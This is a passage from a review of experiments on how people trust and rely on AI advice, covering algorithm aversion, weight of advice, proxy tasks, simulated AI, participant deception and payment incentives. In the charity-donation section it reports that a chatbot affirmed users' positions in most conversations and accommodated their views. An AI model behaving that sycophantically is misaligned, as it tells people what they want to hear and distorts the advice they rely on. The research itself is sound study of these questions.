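Compliance is by far the most common measure and one of the least informative. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and two participants each accept 80 recommendations. The first accepts all the correct recommendations and none of the wrong ones, while the second accepts all 20 wrong ones and only 60 of the correct ones. Their compliance is the same, but the first has used the system perfectly and the second has done worse than someone who accepted everything. Only four papers broke compliance or requests down by whether the system was right.

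Counting only switches to the AI's answer excludes cases where the participant agreed from the start, so initial agreement is not counted as influence. Requests for advice are harder to interpret as trust, because people may also ask when they are unsure of themselves.

Researchers also study delegation, in which a participant lets the system decide, often before seeing any of its answers. The participant cannot check the advice or adopt only part of it, so delegating seems closer to trust than accepting a suggestion. The best-known experiment on algorithms and trust used this measure.

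### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how people respond to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same information.

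The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers. A second saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants and the right answers. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, with one choice covering all ten.

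The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants'. Among participants who saw both sets of practice predictions, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and those who had seen their own results were not similarly reluctant to rely on their own forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues found this pattern in three further experiments. In one, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers, and their errors were about twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model's predictions and those of another participant. People who had seen the model outperform the human were still less likely to choose it than those who had not seen its results, though in one of the four experiments this difference could have been due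 to chance.

Seeing the model err also lowered people's stated confidence in it, which suggests that the choice reflected trust. Something other than trust also affected the choice, because across the studies, most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

Part of the lost confidence was also a reasonable correction. In the large air-passenger experiment, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had watched it expected about 15, still far too many. They were wrong, though, to abandon the model for a worse alternative.

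The word "aversion" can also make the effect sound larger than it was. Among participants in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 55% of those who had seen it err chose the model, compared with 63% of those who had not seen its results.

### Advice labelled as coming from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked 202 people to guess the weight of a man in a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label.

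The result was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs or whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to guess the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. By the reasoning above, the person's advice should get a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight close to 1, but participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34. "Appreciation" here means that people discounted the algorithm's advice less than a person's.

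Responses to algorithmic advice also depended on who received it. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in US national security. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. The professionals' low weights probably reflect confidence in their own judgement more than their view of algorithms. Most experiments on advice use amateurs, so they may overestimate how far experts would follow an AI.

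### Why the two results differ

Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, while the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments appeared among people who had watched the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly split. The two papers' findings are therefore consistent for people who have no experience of an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also note that other researchers often cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as showing a general dislike of algorithms, which it did not claim.

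People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the air-passenger task with 403 people, without showing them any past performance. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% let the algorithm determine their bonus, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the gap must come mainly from people's higher opinion of their own estimates than of other participants'. A researcher who saw only the 66% figure might conclude that a third of people distrust algorithms.

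The two measures can also make the same attitude look different. A person who would give an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45 is taking it seriously, but if they have to choose one estimate, they may well choose their own, which looks like complete rejection of the algorithm's.

Other work also suggests that people's preference between a human and an algorithm depends on what they know. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data behind a well-known claim that people always prefer human medical providers to AI. They found that this held only when the two had performed equally well in the past. When the AI had the better record, people preferred the AI. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings that people were about equally divided between a person and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards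 the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. These results do not reflect one general level of trust in algorithms.

### Trust or a habit of averaging

Someone who always splits the difference between two estimates will have a weight of advice of 0.5 with any adviser, so the measure would reflect this habit rather than trust in the adviser. Love and colleagues collected enough data from each person to examine this. Their 89 participants each judged the proportions of blue and orange in a patterned display more than 100 times, usually with a recommendation before the second judgement. They saw the correct answer after each trial.

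The average weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32 when the recommendations went from very accurate to poor, then rose to 0.46 when they became accurate again. Participants were clearly responding to the adviser's quality, not just splitting the difference out of habit. The partial recovery fits Dietvorst's finding that errors have a lasting effect, although participants had also become slightly better at the task by then and needed less help.

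Still, participants responded much less than they should have. Applying the formula for the best weight to the reported errors gives roughly 0.95 for the accurate recommendations and a little under 0.3 for the poor ones. The weights participants used were close to the best weight for poor advice but far below it for good advice. Truncating the extreme values may explain some of the shortfall, but the pattern fits people who judge the adviser and also tend to compromise.

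The first poor recommendation came without warning from a source that had been reliable until then, and it was often far from what the participant had just seen. Participants still moved their answers about halfway towards it, giving it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. This could reflect trust built up over the earlier trials or a habit of compromise.

Love and colleagues also tested whether people trust advice less, or themselves less, when the advice is far from their own estimate. In the simplest of the three models they compared for each person, the person moves the same share of the distance towards the advice however far away it is. This model fitted best for 36 of the 89 participants in both accurate phases, and for 77 in at least one. Nobody consistently trusted distant advice less, and only four consistently gave it more weight. The paper's title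 calls moving by a constant share "a simple averaging strategy", which is a little strong, because the model also fits someone who always ignores or always adopts the advice, and fewer than half of the participants followed it throughout.

The experiment has another limitation as evidence about AI, which is that participants were left to infer that the recommendations came from a computer.

A single weight of advice is weak evidence of trust because it also reflects habit and self-confidence, to an unknown degree. Comparing randomly assigned groups largely avoids this problem, so the difference between the weights of 0.45 and 0.30 in Logg's photograph experiment is better evidence of what people thought of the source.

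### Control and conversation in newer experiments

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, adapted a 2018 follow-up study by Dietvorst's team to a new task, with 280 participants. People predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, for a bonus that depended on accuracy. They learned that a model's predictions were off by 80 bikes on average, and some then chose whether to use it. Of these, 51% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 74% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

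Participants who were allowed to adjust a model's predictions were more willing to use it than those who were not, although the model was equally accurate in both groups. A refusal to delegate therefore partly reflects reluctance to give up control, which matters when delegation is used as a measure of trust. Showing participants how the model worked made no clear difference to their choice.

Changing a model's predictions is also not always a sign of distrust. In this experiment, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Those 67 seem to have used the predictions and corrected them where they looked wrong.

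In most of this research, the advice is a single number, whereas people now get advice from chatbots in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied advice given in conversation, using 572 participants. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some made it without any discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who had a chat whether their adviser was an AI or a person.

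Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human adviser, by nearly one standard deviation. But they gave similar amounts on average: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between these amounts was statistically significant, though the evidence that the chatbot had no effect was weak.

The experiment gave trust little chance to affect the result, so it is weak evidence that reported trust is unrelated to behaviour. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90. A participant who trusted the chatbot far more would have had no reason to give a different sum. There was also no correct amount that a better adviser could have known.

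The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When asked directly how to divide the money, without a conversation, the same model gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated the user's point of view. This is a problem for measuring trust in chatbots because it brings the advice closer to the user's initial view, and weight of advice is least reliable when the two are close.

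### Small samples and closed data

Many experiments in this field may not be reliable enough to build on. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of papers in search of ideas for helping people make financial decisions. He complains of weak theory, samples too small to detect the effects being studied, and analyses that gave researchers several chances to find a result. Few researchers had preregistered their studies by publishing a plan before collecting data, and fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When he emailed researchers for data and materials, about 20% replied within a day and most never replied.

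This is one reader's experience, not a systematic count, but the survey by Vereschak and colleagues supports the complaint about sample size. Its median study had 48 participants. Logg's labels shifted the weight of advice by a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation. A researcher needs about 85 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 24 in each, the chance is about one in three. Small studies that do find such an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

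Collins's criticism applies less to the main experiments in this section. Logg and colleagues preregistered most of their experiments and published their data. Dietvorst and colleagues also published theirs, and repeated the air-passenger study with more than twice as many people because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The experiments on bicycle rentals and charity donations were preregistered. Collins says that there are exceptions, and that the researchers who answered him typically worked in economics, management and business schools, as do several of the researchers behind these experiments. He mostly criticises computer science and human-computer interaction, the fields that test most of the new AI systems.

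Collins does not expect many replications to settle the matter, because many of these experiments depend on custom-built models and software that other researchers cannot easily recreate. Label experiments are easier to repeat. To repeat Logg's first study, researchers need only a photograph, a number and two descriptions of where the number came from, and they could name a current chatbot as the source.

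## Simplified tasks and simulated AI: judging the fat in a meal

Testing an AI system on the decision it will eventually support is slow and expensive, so researchers often simplify. They may give participants an artificial task, known as a proxy task, and may write the AI's advice themselves instead of building a system. Two experiments on the fat content of meals both used made-up advice and compared a proxy task with a task closer to the real decision.

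The experiments are from research on explainable AI, or systems that give reasons for their output. In a common proxy task, participants see an AI's explanation and predict what the AI will decide. Someone who can predict a system presumably understands it, and researchers hope that people who understand it will know when to follow it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from this task carry over to people who make the decision themselves.

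### Predicting the AI or making the decision

In the proxy task, 183 people looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. They saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted whether the AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. For half the plates, the AI's explanation was four photographs of meals it classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

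In the actual task, 102 people saw the same plates without the true fat content and judged for themselves whether it was above the percentage. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations that again used examples for half the plates and ingredients for the other half.

The researchers simulated the AI, making it right 75% of the time and giving it mistakes that an image-recognition program might make. It labelled churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce in one set of examples, and apples and beets as avocados and bacon in one ingredient list. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5, and later chose which version of the AI they trusted more.

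| | Proxy task, examples | Proxy task, ingredients | Actual task, examples | Actual task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when shown examples, while people who made the decisions trusted it more when shown ingredient lists. Both differences were statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues report getting the same main results when they repeated both experiments, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance.

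In the actual task, participants also put more trust in the less useful version, the one with ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with examples. However, their trust ratings did match how often they followed the AI. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its recommendation. The published averages imply that participants followed about 74% of recommendations with ingredient lists and 68% with examples.

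Participants also knew very little about the fat content of meals. Those without help were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Those with recommendations and explanations were right 74% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Much of their compliance may therefore reflect this ignorance rather than trust in the AI.

### Attention and thinking aloud

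Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. Participants have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but they can judge a meal by glancing at the photograph and accepting the recommendation. People tend to avoid mental effort, and participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the examples. They may have preferred the examples in that task because they had to study the explanations. When judging meals, they may have skipped the ingredient lists and followed the AI, and so missed more of its errors. They may also have thought that an AI with a demanding explanation was more competent.

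This account is plausible, but the researchers did not measure attention directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. Only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so only they could compare each explanation with it. Proxy-task participants earned $2 for about seven minutes, while participants in the actual task earned $5 for about ten and rated their trust more often. None of these differences would obviously make people's preference switch, but the experiments cannot rule them out.

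A smaller study gave the attention account some unexpected support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in person while thinking aloud (saying what was going through their minds), a method researchers routinely use to learn how people use an interface. Eight of the 11 preferred the examples and nine said they trusted them more. These results match those from the proxy task rather than those from the online version of the actual task, in which 37% of participants preferred the examples. If each of the 11 had the same 37% chance of preferring the examples, eight or more would do so only about 2% of the time.

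Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud changed how participants decided. Talking about an explanation forces people to pay attention to it, as the proxy task does. But these participants also differed from the online workers in education and setting. Although many said that errors were easier to spot with examples, they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples. This is the opposite of the online result, and not what one would expect if closer attention helped people catch errors.

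Asking participants to think aloud can still suggest what to test. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Their comments and behaviour suggested that explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect reliance. The researchers then tested these features in a separate controlled experiment.

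### How much the fat experiments can support

One clear case is enough to show that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often this happens. The differences in average trust were also small, at 0.15 and 0.24 of a point on a five-point scale. Participants caught 63% of errors with one kind of explanation and 48% with the other, but each participant saw only about three errors with each kind, so the gap amounts to less than half an error per person.

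The experiments covered one everyday topic and used participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Trust was measured with a single rating, which wording or mood can sway more easily than a longer questionnaire. The "actual" task was artificial, because nobody ate the meals or planned a diet around them. Buçinca and colleagues call it actual because the participants were people who might use such a system, and they used it for its intended purpose. That description is fair for an app aimed at the general public, but it would not be fair if the same people were judging X-rays.

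There is also little reason to think that examples are generally the better kind of explanation. Raees and Papangelis list three studies in which example-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance and one in which explanations based on logical rules improved it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity and advises readers to treat any single study as evidence about one configuration.

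### Proxy tasks after 2020

Researchers still use the prediction task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) concedes that success at the task does not necessarily mean people and AI will perform well together, but defends it as a minimal requirement. The paper argues that an explanation is unlikely to improve people's decisions if they cannot use it to predict the AI even in a controlled setting.

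The fat experiments cast some doubt on this. When the examples were misleading, participants in the proxy task correctly predicted the AI's decision only 40% of the time, yet participants in the actual task, who saw very similar examples, caught 63% of its errors. Someone who sees that the AI has matched churros with fries can reject its recommendation without being able to predict what it would decide about another plate.

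The obvious next step would be to use a language model to repeat Buçinca's comparison, giving people the same explanations in a prediction task and a real decision. Newer work has mostly tested related questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, people and language models try to predict a model's behaviour with and without seeing that model's own explanations.

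Using language models as participants makes the task cheaper but even less like a real decision. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations, in which case a correct prediction does not show that the explanation helped. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) provides weak evidence in favour of simulation. A simulated user study of fraud detection and a real one both found three kinds of explanation about equally useful, but the real study was small.

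Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models could stand in for people in an experiment on reliance. The 50 human participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain, depending on the subject, and 6% to 15% of the time when it sounded unsure. One small language model always chose to look the answer up, while another relied on the AI most of the time even when it sounded unsure.

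The most accurate substitute was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no variation would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only one human experiment and used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the strongest models of 2026. Stronger models might be more accurate, but researchers would have to check them against human data before relying on them.

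### Why researchers script the advice

Simulated AI is common; seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. Researchers often call the method "Wizard of Oz", after the man who operates the wizard from behind a curtain. A person may write the advice beforehand or produce it live. Roboticists also use the method, as in an evacuation study where a hidden operator controlled the robot.

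The main benefit of simulating the AI is control over its errors. Researchers can't choose which mistakes a real food-recognition program makes, but Buçinca's team could place six errors at the same points in the sequence for every participant. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) quotes a later study in which Buçinca and two co-authors explained that they had not trained a model because they wanted to control the type and frequency of the AI's errors.

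Deception can also separate the effect of people's beliefs from the effect of an AI's behaviour. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), researchers told participants that some players were AI or under AI control, although every player was human. Other researchers simulate AI to get better performance than existing systems offer. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues hired five customer-support workers to play a chatbot, hoping that the findings would still hold as real chatbots improved.

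But Collins points out that such findings apply to real AI only if participants believed the deception and would have behaved the same way with a real system, and researchers rarely test either assumption. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, adds that realistic simulations are hard to design because real models behave in complex ways. This difficulty matters most in studies of whether people catch errors, because the result depends on what the errors look like.

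Some researchers also misstate how accurate a real model is. Collins describes an experiment in which participants read that an AI was 85% accurate and then practised on cases chosen to match that figure. In one later phase, the predictions they saw were only 58.3% accurate. The researchers were studying anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an AI's advice. Collins objects that they had given participants good reason to trust the AI, so following it was not clearly a bias.

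### When participants suspect a trick

Suspicion is a particular problem in research on trust. Participants who think the AI is fake may ignore its advice because they distrust the researchers, which will look the same in the data as distrust of AI.

Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* reviews how suspicion affects behaviour in psychology experiments. It defines deception as giving participants false information, not merely withholding information. The clearest evidence comes from research on conformity, in which people hear others' answers before giving their own. In 10 of 14 studies, participants who suspected deception conformed less than those who did not, and most of these differences were medium to large. The other four showed no significant difference.

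Experiments on AI advice can closely resemble the older studies. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral decisions after hearing what they thought was an AI's answer. A hidden assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice, which the researchers explained only afterwards. If suspicion makes participants conform less, as it did in the older studies, such an experiment would underestimate how far people follow an AI.

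The conformity studies cannot show that suspicion caused the difference, because independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less likely to conform. Studies that deliberately made participants suspicious are better evidence. In these studies, a general warning that some experiments involve deception usually had no effect, but specific tip-offs often changed behaviour. Most of this research dates from the 1960s and 1970s.

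Hertwig and Ortmann also describe a mock jury study in which one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five said they had wondered whether it was genuine, and two looked for hidden observers even as they helped.

More recent evidence is more reassuring. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a 2019 study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch in which more than 600 people played economic games. Those who had been deceived in earlier experiments were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious participants behaved much like the rest. But the games did not involve AI advice. Suspicion may matter more in experiments on AI, because participants who doubt that the AI is real have a direct reason to treat its advice differently.

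Researchers often ask participants after an experiment whether they suspected deception, and may exclude those who did. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* notes that in several studies, people who reported suspicion had behaved as if the deception had worked. Excluding them may therefore remove usable data, and it does not remove people who hide their suspicions.

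### Economists and interface researchers

Experimental economists generally do not deceive participants, and Collins writes that those who do should not expect to publish. Economists study how people respond to payoffs and rules, so participants need to believe the instructions. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) argues that deception is especially harmful online, where researchers around the world share the same workers and any distrust would spread to other studies. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) tested this concern by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and inviting them back. The deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they played, which partly supports the economists' rule.

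According to Collins, researchers who study computer interfaces have no such norm and often want to use richer tasks than they can build a working AI for. Economists usually use statistical prediction tasks, such as predicting how well a student will do, for which they can quickly build a real model. These models tend to predict much better than people, so people do best by letting the model decide. Such tasks are useful for studying whether people delegate, but they reveal little about how people and AI work together. The two fields' findings on trust may therefore differ partly because they use different tasks.

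An experiment can mislead participants without telling them anything false. Logg's "algorithm" for estimating someone's attractiveness was an average of other people's estimates. Collins argues that people who read that an "algorithm" had made the estimate would imagine something more sophisticated. This weakens Logg's results as evidence about AI, but they still show how people respond to the word "algorithm".

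Language models have made it easier to use a real AI, and Collins thinks researchers now have much less excuse for using a fake one. With a real AI, though, they lose some control, because they cannot decide exactly when a chatbot will make a mistake.

### Choosing a kind of experiment

*A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) is a guide to these choices. It classifies experiments by whether they involve a working AI, whether researchers developed that AI only for a study, and whether people use it in its normal setting.

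| Type | AI | Setting | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Only a label or description | Usually controlled | Cheap, and can cover situations nobody could stage | Participants do not use an AI |
| Stylised | Developed for research | Controlled | Tight control over what the AI does | Unlike the systems people normally use |
| Quasi-natural | Developed for other purposes | Controlled | Realistic AI | Less control over the AI |
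| Natural | Developed for other purposes | Where people normally use it | Realistic AI and setting | Hard to repeat or generalise |

Alekseev and Strobel class Dietvorst's admissions experiment as stylised, because his team built the model for the experiment. The trust game with GPT-4o would be quasi-natural. They consider no type best and advise researchers to choose one that suits their question. A researcher who wants to know whether the mere thought of an AI changes behaviour may not need a working one. In some market experiments, for instance, participants are told that they may be trading with algorithms but never trade with one. Economists can run these experiments without lying, as long as the possibility is real.

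Buçinca's simulated AI is hard to assign to one of the guide's four types. It was more than a label, because participants saw specific recommendations, but no program produced them. The guide also barely covers deception, although in all four types, what participants' behaviour means depends on whether they believe the AI is real.

Its most useful advice for this problem is to combine types of experiment. Researchers could use scripted errors to test whether attention explains Buçinca's reversal, then give people a working food-recognition app and see which explanations help them catch its real mistakes.

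## Payment and stakes in experiments with AI advice

A participant who follows a bad recommendation in an experiment usually loses a few cents or nothing. Trust involves vulnerability, so whether an experiment measures trust depends partly on how researchers pay participants. Payment also affects how hard participants think, and those who do not want to think can copy the AI's answer.

### What researchers pay

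Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for money) made decisions with help from AI. They took papers up to 2021 from an earlier survey and searched six conferences for later ones. Their search ended in November 2023, so the review misses most of the work on recent chatbots. It also leaves out studies that recruited only students or an organisation's own employees.

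Of the 97 papers, 83 reported base pay, which participants get for finishing the task, and 52 reported a bonus. Of these, 47 reported both. Eight papers did not mention payment. These totals imply that 36 papers reported only base pay, although the review's text gives 41. So in more than a third of the papers, participants apparently earned the same whether or not they decided carefully.

Researchers rarely explained how they decided what to pay participants. A few tied base pay to the minimum wage or to the recruitment website's recommendation, and some ran a pilot study to see how long the task took. Researchers said even less about how they chose the size of a bonus.

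Bonus schemes gave participants different reasons to be careful. One study paid participants $1 for taking part and a further $5 if they got more than 65% of their answers right, so someone far above or below that mark had little reason to worry about the next decision. A second study paid 5 cents for every correct label, so each answer counted equally. A third paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and took away 2 cents for a wrong one.

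In 36 of the papers, researchers explained why they used incentives, most often to make the experiment more like a real decision. Only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results. The few studies that varied payment had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance (accepting wrong advice), while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust. Kaur and colleagues note that these studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so they can't tell from their review when payment matters.

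Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step framework for future studies. Researchers should decide what the payment is meant to achieve, set a fair base pay, design any bonus around the behaviour they want to encourage, ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivating, and consider how the scheme may have shaped the results. The review also offers a template for reporting these choices and a public database of past schemes. These would at least let readers see what participants had at stake. It is unknown whether they would make findings more reliable, and Kaur and colleagues leave that test to future work.

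Vereschak and colleagues looked more directly at vulnerability in their survey. In 12 of the studies they covered, participants had nothing at stake, real or imagined. Of 65 quantitative studies, 20 had real consequences and 48 had virtual ones, such as a simulated car crash or an injury to an imaginary teammate; some had both. Money was at stake in 12 of the 65, and participants could lose money as well as gain it in only four of those. Other researchers made participants wait a few seconds after each mistake, or let them work on a long puzzle and lose in the end.

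Bonuses were much more common in Kaur's review than in the earlier survey, probably because Kaur's review covers only studies of crowd workers, who usually take part mainly for money. The earlier survey includes many studies of robots and automated vehicles, where researchers can simulate an accident more easily than they can assign it a monetary value.

### When it pays to follow the AI

A simple model can illustrate why small payments are a problem for measuring trust, though people do not calculate like this before every answer.

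Suppose a person gains G for a right answer and loses L for a wrong one. Deciding alone takes effort worth c, while copying the AI takes none. The person expects to be right with probability s when deciding alone and with probability p when following the AI. The expected payoffs are:

deciding alone: sG − (1 − s)L − c

following the AI: pG − (1 − p)L

Following the AI pays at least as well as deciding alone when

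p ≥ s − c/(G + L)

Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when deciding alone, with 10 cents at stake and effort worth 2 cents. Deciding alone earns them 8 cents on average, minus 2 cents of effort. Following an AI that is right 60% of the time earns the same 6 cents, so they gain by following any AI they believe is more accurate than that. This threshold is 20 percentage points below their own accuracy because the effort divided by the stake is 2/10, or 0.2. With $100 at stake and the same effort, the threshold rises to 79.98%, almost equal to their own accuracy.

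Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived the same rule from an earlier model of AI-assisted decisions. They point out that a rational person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is, and knows their own judgement is better, may still follow its advice because overruling it isn't worth the effort. A researcher who sees this might wrongly conclude that the person overestimates the AI.

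Under flat pay, G and L are both zero in money terms. A participant who cared only about money and effort would then follow the AI every time, whatever they thought of it. Real participants don't do this, so many must want to be right for other reasons, such as pride or interest in the task. G and L should include those motives too. If the motives are strong, an extra 10 cents may change behaviour very little.

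The model leaves out a good deal. Someone with $100 at stake would probably think longer, which would take more effort and raise their chance of being right. People can also check part of an answer instead of choosing between full effort and none. Higher stakes make no difference to participants who copy the AI because they don't know the subject.

### Ten cents for a correct prediction

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the largest test of stakes, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates had wanted to see their date again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Everyone earned $1.50, and a randomly chosen group also earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4.

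The bonus did not significantly change how often participants' final answers matched the model's, or how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing with it. It also did not change how much they said they trusted the model. These results held both before and after participants learned, halfway through, how accurate they and the model had been.

With about 1,000 people in each payment group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as an eighth of a standard deviation. Its measures were also sensitive enough to detect an effect of the model's stated accuracy. Before seeing any results, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read a lower figure or none, although its predictions were the same.

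However, the null result may have arisen partly because participants had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's, so they had already done the work of deciding. In the illustrative model, c is then close to zero, and the threshold is p ≥ s whatever the payment. Stakes should matter more when people can use the AI to avoid thinking, which this experiment did not allow.

Yin and colleagues dropped the bonus from their two later experiments because it had made no difference in the first. They warn, however, that they tested only a narrow range of payments, and that higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

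### Newer experiments on the size of the stakes

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people more to lose and let them decline to answer any question. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake.

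In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. For the others, answers did not affect pay. In the first experiment, with 812 people, participants who could ask the AI for advice did so on an average of 5.44 of the six questions without stakes and 4.93 with them. In the second, with 843 people, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and the averages were 5.27 without stakes and 4.53 with them. The reminders may explain the larger difference, but the researchers also stopped asking participants how confident they were in this experiment.

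Payment also made participants with access to the AI more accurate. They got 10% of answers right without stakes and 17% with them in the first of these experiments, and 11% and 16% in the second. Because the advice was equally bad with and without stakes, Marcoccia and colleagues think people probably relied on it less when mistakes cost money.

The stakes did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. In the experiment with reminders, participants without the AI declined 32% of questions when nothing was at stake and 41% when money was. Those with access to it declined 2% and 8%. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no significant interaction between the two in any of the three experiments. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, and participants who saw it still declined only 7%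 of questions with money at stake.

The option to decline makes this design more informative about trust than a plain bonus. Since declining cost nothing, answering made financial sense only for people who thought their answer was more likely right than wrong. People who copied the AI therefore either believed it or did not care much about 10 cents. Their confidence suggests that many believed it, since with money at stake, confidence averaged 73.5 among people with access to the AI and 37.7 among people without it.

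But the payoffs did not determine everyone's behaviour. People without the AI had low confidence on average but still answered about four-fifths of the questions in that experiment, and many seem to have guessed despite the penalty. Those with the AI lost about 6 cents a question on average, yet few skipped questions, which would have cost them nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern.

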